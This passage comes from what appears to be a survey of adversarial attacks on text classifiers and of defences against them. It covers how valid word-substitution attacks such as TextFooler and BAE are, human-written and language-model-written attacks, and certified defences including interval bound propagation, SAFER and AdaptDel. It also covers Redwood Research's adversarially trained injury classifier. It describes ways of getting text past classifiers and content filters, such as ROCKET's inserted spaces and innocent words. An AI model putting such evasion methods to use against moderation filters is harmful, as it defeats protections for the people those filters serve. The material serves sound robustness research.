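Here P(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and p is the share of substitutions that are valid. An attack counts as valid only if all its substitutions are valid. With p = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. For two words, the chance is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and for three it is about 1.4%. The formula averages these chances over the number of words each successful attack changed, which gives about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

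Raising p to the power i treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that this assumption is false, but argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower. Three of the four attacks choose their final substitution to stay close to the original, so the earlier ones must be worse than average. If two substitutions have a 40% and an 8% chance of being valid, their average is 24%, but the chance that both are valid is only 3.2%, compared with the 5.8% found by squaring the average. Readers may also become less tolerant as changes accumulate.

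Dependence can also raise the share of valid attacks, because some texts have good synonyms throughout and others have almost none. If every substitution were valid in 24% of texts and none were valid in the rest, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. For attacks that change three words, the ratings are compatible with any share from zero to 24%, so the published estimate could be several times too low. Even so, most attacks probably change the meaning, unless substitutions in lightly edited texts are much better than average.

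The requirement that every substitution preserve meaning is more questionable than the independence assumption. If an attack changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a news item about football, the meaning changes but the topic is still sport, so a classifier that then labels the item as business is wrong. The formula would still count the attack as invalid because of that one substitution.

Hauser and colleagues also found a fault that helps explain why TextFooler's texts stray so far from the originals. The attack's filter compares each new version of the text with the previous version, so the text can drift a little further from the original at every step. When they made the filter compare each version with the original instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate against ordinary BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Yoo and Qi took TextFooler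 from the same software library, so drift may also account for some of the attack's successes in their experiments.

### A defence without an adaptive test

Hauser and colleagues built a defence to support their case that BERT is more robust than the attacks suggest. During training, they replaced up to 40% of the important words in each text with random words from a list of similar ones, and trained on both the altered and original texts. This is ordinary data augmentation rather than adversarial training, because it doesn't use an attack. To classify a text, their system makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, and adds up the model's scores. The table gives TextFooler's success rates.

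| Defence | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial training, examples made offline | 56.2% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial training, examples made online | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| Random replacement | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| Random replacement and eight copies | 3.9% | 4.4% |

The low figures in the last row are not comparable with the others because they do not come from an adaptive attack. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the model alone, then passed the successful texts through the eight-copy step to see how many still fooled it. A real attacker would query the whole system. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the system would still be hard to attack, but they did not test it. SAFER, a similar defence, did much worse when Li and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble.

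The other rows are a fairer comparison. On AG News, online adversarial training protected BERT better than random replacement, but it took 160 hours, compared with five and a half for random replacement. On Yelp, random replacement did better, though Hauser and colleagues stopped the online adversarial training there while the model was still improving.

They take the success of random replacement as a sign that the attacks work mostly by inserting words that are rare in BERT's training data. On Yelp, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 19 times. The rarity of the new words explains why BERT misclassifies such a text, but the misclassification is still an error if a reader can tell what the label should be.

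### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label over 3,000 texts as positive or negative. Some texts were originals, and others came from nine word-replacement attacks on undefended sentiment classifiers. Participants saw one text at a time, without the other version for comparison. They correctly labelled 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals.

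Readers also mislabel some unaltered texts, so the attacks didn't cause all of the mistakes in the 28% that readers got wrong. If each attack either preserved or reversed the sentiment, and readers made mistakes at the same rate as on unaltered texts, then about 22% of the attacks reversed it. If the attacks instead garbled some texts so badly that readers had to guess, then about 44% of the texts were garbled.

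Readers' accuracy varied widely between attacks. They gave the correct label to only 55.4% of BAE's texts, which is little better than guessing, and to 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, and the difference from their accuracy on the original texts was not statistically significant. BAE and BERT-Attack choose words that fit the sentence, but such words can reverse its meaning, since "terrible" fits most sentences that contain "wonderful".

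This weakens one part of the evidence against adversarial training. Models trained on synonyms resisted BAE and BERT-Attack poorly, but many of those apparent failures may be texts whose correct label had changed. BBA's success against BERT trained on TextFooler is harder to dismiss this way, because BBA uses TextFooler's candidate words.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) also asked people for labels, but used longer IMDB reviews, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The four studies got very different results for the same attack.

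| Study | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes kept the meaning of the passage | 3.28 out of 5 on average |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one substitution kept the meaning of a short fragment | 24% of substitutions valid, so an estimated 4% of attacks |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of the altered text | 85.9% correct |
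| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of the altered text | 93% unchanged |

In the last study, one attack changed the meaning of a film review but not its correct label. The reviewer had called the film one of the dullest ever made, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". That reversed the sentence, but the rest of the review was still hostile, and readers gave the altered version the most negative rating possible. RoBERTa, the classifier under attack, labelled it positive. The attack is invalid by the standard of Hauser and colleagues, but the classifier was still plainly wrong about the review.

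A label captures little of a text's meaning, and a long review contains many clues to the label. Readers can also get half of two-way labels right by guessing, which doesn't help them in the same way with a question about meaning. Judgements also depend on how the texts are presented. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the altered word because they suspect that people comparing two long documents overlook small changes, but highlighting draws attention to the worst part of the text.

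Other studies found the same difference when they asked both questions about the same attacks. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020), readers gave the original and altered texts the same label in 94% of judgements and found their meaning similar in 85%. Attacks can also rank differently on the two questions. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), which compared three attacks, readers found TextFooler's texts closest to the originals, but another attack kept the sentiment better.

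Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked readers to rate how well the altered texts kept their original meaning, and the average rating was 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings fell as attacks changed more words, but the share of texts that readers labelled correctly did not. The steep decline in Hauser and colleagues' formula may therefore be roughly right for meaning, but there is no sign of it for labels.

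An attack can also change the correct label while preserving the meaning, though this is rarer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" may change the correct label.

If the question is only whether a classifier made an error, the label is the right test. The choice of test greatly affects the estimate of robustness. Hauser and colleagues' BERT classified 97.3% of Yelp reviews correctly before the attack, and its robust accuracy is at most about 94% if 4% of TextFooler's successes count as valid, or about 22% if 85.9% of them do. TextFooler does well on the label test, so the claim that nearly all its successes are meaningless is wrong. The objection to BAE is much stronger on either test.

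### Attacks written by people

If algorithms often spoil the text, people might do better because they understand what they are changing. Mozes and colleagues gave 43 paid participants 170 film reviews and asked them to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words, without changing the sentiment or breaking the grammar. After each replacement, participants saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. The screen also highlighted the words that mattered most to its prediction.

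They fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews. Other readers confirmed the original sentiment in only 58% of those successes, so roughly 28% of all attempts fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. TextFooler fooled the same classifier on 99.4% of the reviews and kept the sentiment in 93% of those. Both sentiment percentages are slightly too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that readers rated exactly neutral.

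Participants had fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews in a practice task that let them ignore the meaning. The drop to 49% shows how much harder the task is for an attacker who can only swap words and must preserve the meaning. It doesn't show that valid attacks are rare, because TextFooler found many on the same reviews. Participants had to make at least 15 attempts per review, but few people would try hundreds of versions, as TextFooler does.

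However, people needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per valid success, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO. The human figure excludes the queries needed to highlight the important words. Even so, a limit of 50 queries per word, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, would not have restricted the human attackers.

### Attackers who needn't be subtle

Another reply to the validity objection is that real attackers don't care whether their text looks natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still have the insult understood. Writing "foo lish" for "foolish" does both, even though readers will notice the space.

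They accordingly rank an attacker's goals, putting fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small edits and good grammar. To imitate real attackers, they wrote ROCKET, a simple method that adds spaces and stray characters, deletes or swaps letters, and attaches a few innocent words such as "peace". It needs only the classifier's decision, not its confidence scores. Against a classifier of hateful tweets, ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of texts with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% with 78 queries.

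Spam gives the argument less support, although spammers are its most natural example. When Chen and colleagues tested attacks on one collection of spam and ordinary emails, ROCKET succeeded on 1.1% of texts, and none of the other attacks they tried exceeded 2.2%. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, which Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize. Participants in the Dyrmishi study thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. A phishing email that looks wrong may not deceive the person who opens it.

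Chen and colleagues reject the demand that attacks be subtle, but they still require the harmful meaning to survive. Their argument therefore defends attacks with clumsy grammar or visible edits, but not attacks that destroy the message. In one of their examples, the word-replacement attack PWWS turns a crude joke into a sentence about a "wassailer", which an abuser would have no reason to send. A real attacker needs to preserve more than the label but can change most of the wording, so the appropriate standard lies between the two that readers applied in the other studies.

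### Attacks written by language models

Language models can rewrite a whole sentence, which might avoid the awkward results of replacing words one at a time. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) takes a paraphrasing model and trains it further to fool a classifier. In a small check on sentences about finance, the original paraphraser kept the correct label every time, but it seldom fooled the classifier. After training, the model fooled the classifier much more often but, as with word replacement, kept the label less often, in 59% of cases. The best competing attack kept it in 50%.

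The paper also warns against comparing such rates across studies, because they depend on the instructions, the data and how strict the readers are. Developers' own checks can be especially small. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which also generates its attacks with a language model, used four human judges and reports that the texts kept their meaning and read naturally. *From Insight to Exploit* includes keeping the meaning in its definition of an adversarial example, but that doesn't show how many of the generated texts meet the definition.

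Some researchers now use a language model instead of human readers. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a word-level attack that needs few queries, had GPT-4o check texts made to fool BERT. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences, and between 61% and 66% of the versions altered by each of five attacks. These scores are harder to interpret than human ones because an edit that fools BERT may also fool GPT-4o, so a low score could reflect GPT-4o's own mistakes.

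The objection that attacks change a text's meaning hardly applies to classifiers that detect machine-written text. The correct label depends on who wrote the text, so machine-written text keeps its label however much a machine rewrites it. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which trains such a detector on adversarial texts from a language model, therefore asked human readers how human the texts seemed.

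### Validity when the model has had adversarial training

Morris, Hauser, Dyrmishi, Mozes and their colleagues all had readers judge attacks on undefended models. The share of attacks that readers judge valid may be lower for adversarially trained models. Training probably removes the easiest successes first, such as those that need only one close synonym, and the attacks that still work would then need more substitutions or worse ones. If so, attack success rates overstate real errors more for trained models than for undefended ones, and comparing the two understates how much training helped.

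*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing trained models on examples that people have checked. Wang, Xu and colleagues used 14 methods to make adversarial examples for five tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and inference. For the automatic attacks, they kept only examples that fooled both BERT and RoBERTa, and dropped word-level ones that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example. At least four of the five gave the original label for only about 10% of the adversarial texts.

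That is far below the 72% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the voting rule explains only part of the gap. If each reader independently chose the original label 72% of the time, at least four of five readers would choose it for 57% of texts. Changing one word is also more likely to alter the answer in paraphrase and inference tasks. Choosing examples that fool several models may have lowered the figure further, since a text whose correct label has changed should "fool" all of them.

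Every model and robust training method that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested did poorly on the examples that passed this check. The average score of ELECTRA, an ordinary pre-trained model, fell from 93.2 on the standard tests to 41.7. Changed labels cannot explain these errors, because the readers had confirmed that the labels were still correct. The robustly trained models did poorly even though the attacks were not aimed at them. By contrast, Yoo and Qi had found that, on long reviews, adversarial training usually corrects most of the errors caused by attacks made before the training.

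The scores still don't measure how often a trained classifier fails on attacked text. Wang, Xu and colleagues deliberately collected examples that several models get wrong, and about 15% of the collection is tests people designed, some of them on skills such as reasoning with numbers. The poor results show that valid errors remain after robust training, but estimating how many would require a new attack on each trained model, with readers checking the successful examples.

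## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even when it targets one trained model and readers check its successes. A proof can supply a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Suppose a developer proves that, for 740 out of 1,000 test texts, a classifier correctly labels every version allowed by the perturbation set. Its certified accuracy is then 74%, and no attack that keeps to that set can bring its accuracy on the 1,000 texts below 74%.

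*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word, but the median IMDB review still had 10^31 versions, too many to check one by one. So the paper used interval bound propagation, which covers all the versions at once but loses some precision.

### Interval bound propagation

Suppose a classifier has to label a review that consists of the single word "good", and the attacker may replace that word with "fine" or "decent". Each word's embedding has two coordinates, a and b. The classifier's single layer computes a positive score of 2a − b and a negative score of 2b − a.

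| Word | a | b | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| decent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

1. Draw the smallest box that contains all three embeddings. Here a runs from 0.5 to 0.8 and b from 0.1 to 0.4.
2. Find the lowest positive score anywhere in the box. It comes from the smallest a and the largest b, and is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6.
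3. Find the highest negative score in the box, which is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.
4. Compare the two. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.3, every word in the box gets the label "positive".

Both extreme scores come from the corner (0.5, 0.4), where there is no word. The method is therefore safe but pessimistic. If the attacker may also use "passable", at (0.3, 0.1), the lowest positive score falls to 0.2 and the highest negative score rises to 0.5, so the proof fails. Yet the classifier labels all four words correctly, and "passable" itself scores 0.5 for positive and −0.1 for negative.

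A longer text has one box for each word, so the computation grows with the number of words rather than the number of possible combinations of substitutions. In a deeper network, the range of each output becomes one side of the box for the next layer. The boxes tend to get looser from layer to layer because each one includes combinations of values that no real text produces.

Separate boxes for each word allow every word to change at once, so a cap on the number of edits needs a different starting point. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) start from every text that is one edit away from the original. For a cap of three edits, they triple each text's distance from the original in embedding space, pass the results through the first layer, and draw a box around the outputs.

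### Training on the bound

Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a classifier that a developer has trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues therefore trained on the bound itself. If x̂ is the altered text that an attack finds and U is the highest loss that the interval bounds allow, then

$$L\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;U_\theta(x,y)$$

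The middle term is the worst-case loss, which both adversarial training and certified training aim to reduce. Adversarial training reduces the left-hand term, a lower bound that can become small while the worst-case loss stays large. Certified training reduces the right-hand term, which the worst-case loss can never exceed.

Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of U and the ordinary loss. They began with very small boxes and enlarged them gradually, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. They also let training adjust the embeddings before they drew the boxes, so that the boxes could fit closely around synonyms. Without this step, certified accuracy was at most 52.2%.

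Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler way to get a guarantee, but it would also give some words with opposite meanings the same embedding. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Certified training on film reviews

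Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. They attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with a version of the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues. The table shows their results for a convolutional network, the most robust of their three models.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
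|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The certified model's true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by less than one point. The augmented model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. On unaltered reviews, the certified model's accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary model.

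Augmentation with random examples left many errors because four copies are a tiny sample of 10^31 versions. Even with up to 64 copies, Jia and colleagues found that augmentation fell far short of certified training. Certified training nearly eliminated errors that need many changed words, which augmentation did not prevent. Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence. A model with an attention layer had 70.8% accuracy under attack with augmentation and 73.7% with certified training.

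Jia and colleagues did not test adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow.

### Adversarial training checked exhaustively

Huang and colleagues tested adversarial training and kept the sets of allowed perturbations small enough to try every one. They used shallow convolutional networks and allowed up to three edits in film-review sentences and two in AG News items. A typo could replace a letter only with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. For training, they generated adversarial examples with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters or words to swap.

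| Edits | Training | Unaltered texts | Under HotFlip | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, film reviews | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Synonyms, film reviews | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Typos, AG News | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
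| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For typos in film reviews, adversarial training scored slightly higher than certified training when tested with HotFlip, but its robust accuracy was only about a third of certified training's. Its gain over ordinary training was 38 points when measured with HotFlip, but the true gain was 15.5 points. Certified training reached 73.1% with the same kind of network, so the network was able to resist these typos, but adversarial training with HotFlip failed to find parameters that made it do so.

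A better search might have found the typos that HotFlip missed. In one sentence, for example, exhaustive search flipped the label by changing "seen" to "sern". No sentence in this data set has more than 206 possible single typos, so the attack used in training could have tried them all, though this would have taken longer.

The synonym results are much more favourable to adversarial training, which came within two points of certified training and was more accurate on unaltered reviews. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the sets, which reached 5,136 versions for synonyms and over 1.4 million for typos. But size can't be the whole explanation, because AG News items had up to 260,282 versions and HotFlip overestimated the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy by only four points.

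### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds require access to every layer of the network, but randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT or any other model. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a set of up to 100 related words. It creates altered copies of a text by choosing each word at random from its set, then returns the most common label among the copies.

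The guarantee comes from comparing the copies of the original text with the copies of an attacked one. Suppose the attacker replaces one word with a synonym, and the two words' sets are the same size and share 98% of their members. The random draws can then be paired so that both pick the same word 98% of the time. If the attacker changes R words, the paired copies are identical with a probability of at least 0.98^R, and identical copies get identical labels. The share of copies with any given label can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.98^R. In the worst case the correct label loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the result is safe if

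$$p_{\text{correct}}-p_{\text{runner-up}}\;>\;2\Big(1-\prod_{j=1}^{R}q_j\Big)$$

where p is a label's share of the copies and q_j is the smallest overlap between the set of the jth changed word and that of any of its synonyms. If 90% of copies get the correct label and 10% another, the margin is 0.8. That covers 25 changed words when the overlap is 98%, but only four when it is 90%.

Larger sets overlap more, but they include words that are less suitable. With a convolutional network on IMDB, raising the limit on set size from 20 to 100 words increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered reviews. At 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

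Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, even if the attacker replaces every word that has a listed synonym. In their tests, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% with a convolutional network, though that was more than interval bounds certified. The guarantee is also statistical, because the developer estimates the shares from a finite number of copies and accepts a small chance, such as 1%, that a certificate is wrong.

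RanMASK, which hides words, needs no synonym list. If it hides each word with a probability of 90%, all r changed words are hidden in about 0.9^r of the copies, and the attack has no effect on those. A label with a share μ of the copies is then safe as long as

$$\mu-(1-0.9^{\,r})>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

When 95% of the votes agree, RanMASK's guarantee covers five changed words, and even a unanimous vote covers only six. If RanMASK hid just half the words, the guarantee would not cover any changes.

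### Guarantees against insertions and deletions

The latest of these methods also cover attackers who add or remove words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of hiding them. An inserted word has no effect on a copy from which it has been deleted, so nearly the same argument applies. The simplest method they compare it with deletes 90% of the words in every text, which leaves about 23 words of an average IMDB review. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, and a tuned version, AdaptDel+, chooses how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

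The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the average number of word edits that the guarantee covers, counting misclassified texts as zero. All the classifiers use RoBERTa.

| Data set | Average words | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Edits covered | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
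| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

At a 90% deletion rate, the spam filter's average of 5.03 edits is already close to the limit of six, so covering more edits required a higher rate. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that their methods increase the median number of covered versions by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of versions by more than a million, so even the largest increase amounts to only about five more words.

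For spam, twelve edits are about 5% of an average email, and the filter loses only one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered email. For film reviews, the guarantee covers changes to about 1% of the words, while attackers could change 10% in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Spam may be easier to protect because a filter can recognise it from almost any part of the message.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also attacked AdaptDel and a model adversarially trained with FreeLB, using 200 texts from each data set. TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDB from 94.0% to 10.0% for FreeLB and from 86.0% to 48.5% for AdaptDel. On spam, accuracy fell to 51.0% for FreeLB and only to 94.0% for AdaptDel. FreeLB was somewhat more accurate than AdaptDel on IMDB under two attacks that can also insert words, at 73.0% compared with 66.0% for one of them. None of the attacks was adaptive. Any attack that ran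 for more than two hours counted as a failure, which favours a defence that is slow to query.

Smoothing can in principle protect much larger models, because it treats the classifier as a black box. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by masking random words and filling the gaps with similar ones. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. AdaptDel ran RoBERTa on 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label and on another 4,000 to certify it.

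### The gap between proof and attack

When certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack, the attack may be missing errors or the proof may underestimate the classifier's robustness. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured both accuracies for attackers who insert, delete or replace characters.

Their method, LipsLev, calculates the most that a single character edit can change the difference between two labels' scores. If one edit can change the difference by at most 1 and the correct label leads by 2.4, two edits cannot flip the label. The calculation takes one pass through the network. The table compares LipsLev's results with those of the Charmer attack and, for one edit, with those of an exhaustive search. For each data set, it shows the most accurate of three versions of the network.

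| Data set and edits | LipsLev certificate | Exhaustive search | Under Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, one edit | 38.8% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| AG News, two edits | 13.9% | too slow | 46.5% |
| IMDB, one edit | 31.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| IMDB, two edits | 5.9% | too slow | 59.8% |
| Fake news, one edit | 85.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Fake news, two edits | 68.7% | too slow | 76.0% |

For one edit, Charmer found almost every error, and nearly all of the gap came from the limits of the proof. A low certified figure is therefore not evidence that a classifier is fragile. With HotFlip and typos in film reviews, by contrast, the attack missed most of the errors. The gap is smallest for the fake-news results, but they come from only 50 texts.

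Interval bounds gave a much better certificate than LipsLev for one edit on IMDB, at 61.5%. But calculating them took slightly longer than trying every altered text, because the interval method has to pass each one through the first part of the network.

### What certification costs

All these guarantees reduce accuracy on unaltered texts, but by very different amounts. AdaptDel+ lowered it by one point on spam and 13 on Yelp ratings, while Jia and colleagues' certified training lowered it by eight on IMDB. Their certified network also classified its own training reviews less accurately than an ordinary network classified new ones, so it had underfitted the training data. LipsLev's constraint reduced accuracy the most, from 87.2% to 66.6% in a validation test on film-review sentences, where always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%.

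The calculated bounds also limit which models can be used. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers and expected the bounds to loosen as networks got deeper. LipsLev covers only convolutional networks, and a 2026 work, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, still describes it that way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, have no general limit on how much a small change can alter the output. These models also group characters into tokens before processing them, so one typo can change several tokens.

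A guarantee based on a synonym list does not cover attacks that use words outside the list. TextFooler's successes against SAFER in the benchmark by Li and colleagues therefore do not necessarily contradict SAFER's guarantee. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, but suggest adding a symbol for unknown words to every synonym set as a simple first attempt.

RanMASK and AdaptDel avoid this problem by covering any replacement word, but they therefore also cover edits that change the true label. Deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this film" is a single edit. If AdaptDel certifies the original sentence against one edit, it must give both versions the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

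## Trained classifiers facing human and real-world attackers

A guarantee like AdaptDel's covers a few edited words, but someone trying to get a threat past a filter can rewrite the whole message. Nobody can list every wording of a threat, so the filter's developer can't measure its robust accuracy and needs another way to decide whether the filter is good enough.

The developer might ask how much time or money an attacker must spend to cause an error, how often errors occur in ordinary traffic, or whether any occur at all. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same filter. Suppose a skilled person needs an hour to find a wording that the filter misses, and the developer blocks each such wording after its first use. That would make spamming unprofitable for someone who earns a few cents per message, but it would hardly hinder someone who only needs to send one threat.

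### A filter for injuries in fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a harmless task to stand in for settings where a single error could be catastrophic. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A classifier is meant to reject any continuation that introduces a physical injury to a character, and the model writes another until one passes. An injury that the classifier lets through counts as a "catastrophe".

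The classifier was a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds.

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it described an injury and the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
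2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors returned with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested plausible replacements. This added 4,904.

The attackers could use any story that contained an injury, without being limited to a perturbation set. The researchers had human labellers judge every snippet instead of assuming that an altered text kept its label. The labellers found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten snippets used for training. The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so that any gain would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

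| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's time per failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractor's time per failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly drawn text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attacker's cost. If contractors earned $20 an hour, a failure found with the tool would cost about $9 instead of $4. That increase matters if an attacker needs thousands of failures rather than one. The defender had to collect nearly 19,000 adversarial snippets to produce it.

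The error rate on ordinary text didn't change, but the test was too small to show a moderate improvement. It used 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. If a classifier averages two errors on such a test, a classifier with half its error rate would still make two or more about a quarter of the time. Random testing also finds errors very slowly, at about one for every 50,000 snippets read.

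The filter fails a standard of no errors, and it would be hard to show that any filter met that standard. To be 95% confident that a filter errs on fewer than one text in a million, a developer would have to check about three million random texts and find no errors.

### What the strict threshold contributed

Much of the filter's reliability comes from how readily it rejects text. Ziegler and colleagues set it to reject any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, which also rejects roughly a quarter of harmless continuations. The language model can write a replacement, and people who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations found them about equally good. An email filter couldn't work this way, because it would block a quarter of legitimate mail. The researchers acknowledge that such strict thresholds may not suit other tasks.

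All the classifiers had similar thresholds, so the threshold doesn't explain why attacks took twice as long. But the error rate on ordinary text was already low before any adversarial training, so it can't count as evidence for the method.

### Old failures and new ones

Ziegler and colleagues examined whether repeated adversarial training only replaces a classifier's old errors with new ones. They tested each classifier on the failures that contractors had found in the others. The final classifier resisted the attacks made against earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining errors had been there from the start. Training had removed some errors without creating many new ones. This is better evidence than the word-substitution experiments gave, because people searched for new failures in each version.

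Failures from the adversarially trained classifiers also tended to be less serious, according to a researcher who rated ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier had produced them. One of the worst in a sample from the original classifier mentioned a character's only hand, implying that the other was missing. In the final classifier's sample, one of the worst only implied that a character's father had died.

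However, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. Using the same tool, the researchers found more serious failures that involved direct injury. A more skilled attacker might therefore need less time than the contractors' 26 minutes, or do more damage.

Ziegler reassessed the adversarial training project in September 2022 on the web forum LessWrong, under the username dmz dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. The original goal had been much more ambitious than doubling the attacker's time. Redwood Research, the organisation behind the project, had wanted a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as its researchers could tell. It would have considered this the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high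 reliability, but the project fell short of that goal.

This failure is evidence against one training recipe, and it has several possible causes: the classifier was small, the contractors missed serious failures that the researchers could find, and an attempt to train a language model as an automatic attacker failed. Ziegler and colleagues think many errors came from the classifier's limited ability to understand text. They expected larger models to do substantially better but still leave developers in "qualitatively the same situation".

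### Rephrasing harmful posts before classifying them

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, a December 2025 study of social media filters, Chai, Liu and colleagues write that "AT alone is insufficient", where AT stands for adversarial training. They argue that developers need to know an attack before they can train on it, so adversarial training mostly protects against attacks seen in training.

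They judge a detector D by its worst and its average performance over the set A of all possible attacks:

$$\text{worst}(D)=\min_{a\in A}P(D,a),\qquad \text{average}(D)=\mathbb{E}_{a\in A}\,P(D,a)$$

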